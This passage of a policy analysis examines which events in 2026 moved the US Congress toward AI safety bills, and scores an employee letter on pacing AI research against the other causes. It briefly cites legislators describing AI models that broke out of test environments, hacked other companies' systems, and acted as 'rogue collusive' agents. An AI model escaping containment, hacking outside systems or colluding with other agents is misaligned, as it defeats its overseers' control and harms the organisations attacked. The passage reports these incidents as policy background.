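Supporters could win over four senators. Wiblin names Kennedy, Hawley and Marsha Blackburn as Republicans who have led the push to act on AI, and thinks 60 votes are probably possible. Cruz told reporters he hoped both parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Congress looks unlikely to override a veto of a bill like SAFE, which has one Republican sponsor in either chamber.

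It is also optimistic to assume that all Democrats will vote together. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split because very different kinds of Democrats won. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, while others worry about jobs and investment. A bill needs one more Republican vote for every Democratic senator who opposes it as too weak or too strong, so five defections would raise the number of Republicans needed from four to nine. AP reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could get into a final law.

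### Separating the causes

Between July and December, at least six things could have pushed Washington to act: the letter, the break-in, later incidents, statements by company leaders, the election and a scandal at Nvidia. They overlapped in time, but they would not all have led to the same measures, so it is possible to distinguish some of their effects.

The break-in is the event most likely to have started the legislation. It came before the letter, and legislators from both parties cited it as a reason within two days and were still citing it in November. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In the same release, Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and a "growing chorus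 of warnings from experts". He may have been including the employees, but he did not single them out.

Wiblin believes that later events, the Hugging Face hacks and Coxon's resignation, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. If he is right about Coxon, one employee's resignation built more support than a letter signed by 1,100 employees who kept their jobs. That would fit the reasoning about endorsements against interest, since an employee gives up more by resigning than by signing. But Coxon also had better timing, because he spoke in September, when Congress was coming back and the news was full of rogue agents.

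Senator Adam Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) is the fullest account by a legislator of what moved him. He wrote on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, that experts and executives were delivering a clear message and that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He added that many AI workers live in his state of California and that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years. Obernolte, Lieu, Jacobs and Whitesides are Californians too. That may be because constituents have more influence than strangers, as the phone-call experiment in Michigan suggests, or because Californian politicians know the industry anyway. Either way, AI employees had some of their best access to Congress before they signed anything.

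The break-in does not easily explain the new interest in the speed of AI research. A model attacking another company is a reason to require kill switches, audits and better test environments, which the early bills contained. Limits on capability growth address a different worry, that AI will improve faster than people can keep up. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision also added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Her original bill came out before the letter and the revision came out after it, so in this case the timing is at least compatible with the letter's influence.

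But the timing also fits the rival explanations. Amodei's essay was more recent and far better known than the letter, and METR's report on Anthropic appeared about two weeks before the revised bill. The wording doesn't help much either. "Bounds on the rate of growth" expresses the same idea as pacing but not in the letter's terms, and a legislator could have got the idea from any of these sources.

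The letter may have worked through the company leaders. Amodei signed it, and 46 days later he published an essay with nearly the same title. About 350 of Altman's employees had also signed, which would have made it awkward for him to refuse when Amodei called on the industry to slow down. This fits the view that employees have leverage over their managers but little over the government. But Anthropic had asked on 4 June for a coordinated way to pause, so Amodei might have written much the same essay without the letter. Neither he nor Altman is known to have credited the letter.

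The election explains who will run the committees in January and why the bills stopped overriding stronger state laws. It does not explain the SAFE draft's language on pacing well, because hardly any candidate had campaigned on how fast AI capabilities should grow, and the sponsors published their outline only 16 days after the vote, too soon to have written it from scratch. Nat Purser, who told AP she was more optimistic than a year earlier, gave two other reasons: the public had become more engaged, and several states had begun passing AI laws aggressively.

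The scandal at a major chipmaker began on 29 October, when a newspaper reported that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to its chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. He acknowledged an affair with her and resigned, then returned 11 days later after the president lobbied the board. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he said he had not known that she might be an asset. One senator used the case to argue that technology executives can't police themselves, so it may make a safety law easier to pass. Its direct effect is on chip exports. House leaders from both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which makes these the most likely binding AI measure to come out of the autumn, although the letter did not ask for them.

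### The letter's score in early December

On the five levels of influence, the subject of pacing has risen faster than the letter's own share of the credit.

| Level | Position on 4 December 2026 | The letter's part |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company leaders were in the White House and on Capitol Hill | No clear gain; they had access already |
| Agenda | Bills and drafts address the speed of AI research | Plausible, but shared with Amodei's essays and the METR report |
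| Wording | A discussion draft would let CAISI limit growth in capabilities | Same idea, different terms |
| Binding act | None on frontier safety | None |
| Survival | Nothing yet to survive | None |

The fairest single entry for *Pacing the Frontier* is "agenda", though the evidence even for that is mostly timing. This puts it level with the 2023 extinction statement and above the 2025 superintelligence statement, although Sanders and Casar have since proposed the ban that the 2025 statement asked for. The draft's wording is too tentative to count as the third level, since three House members can publish a discussion draft without anyone else's agreement.

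By then, 18 weeks had passed since the letter. Paul Berg and his colleagues waited 23 months for their guidelines, even though the agency that issued them already wanted to help.
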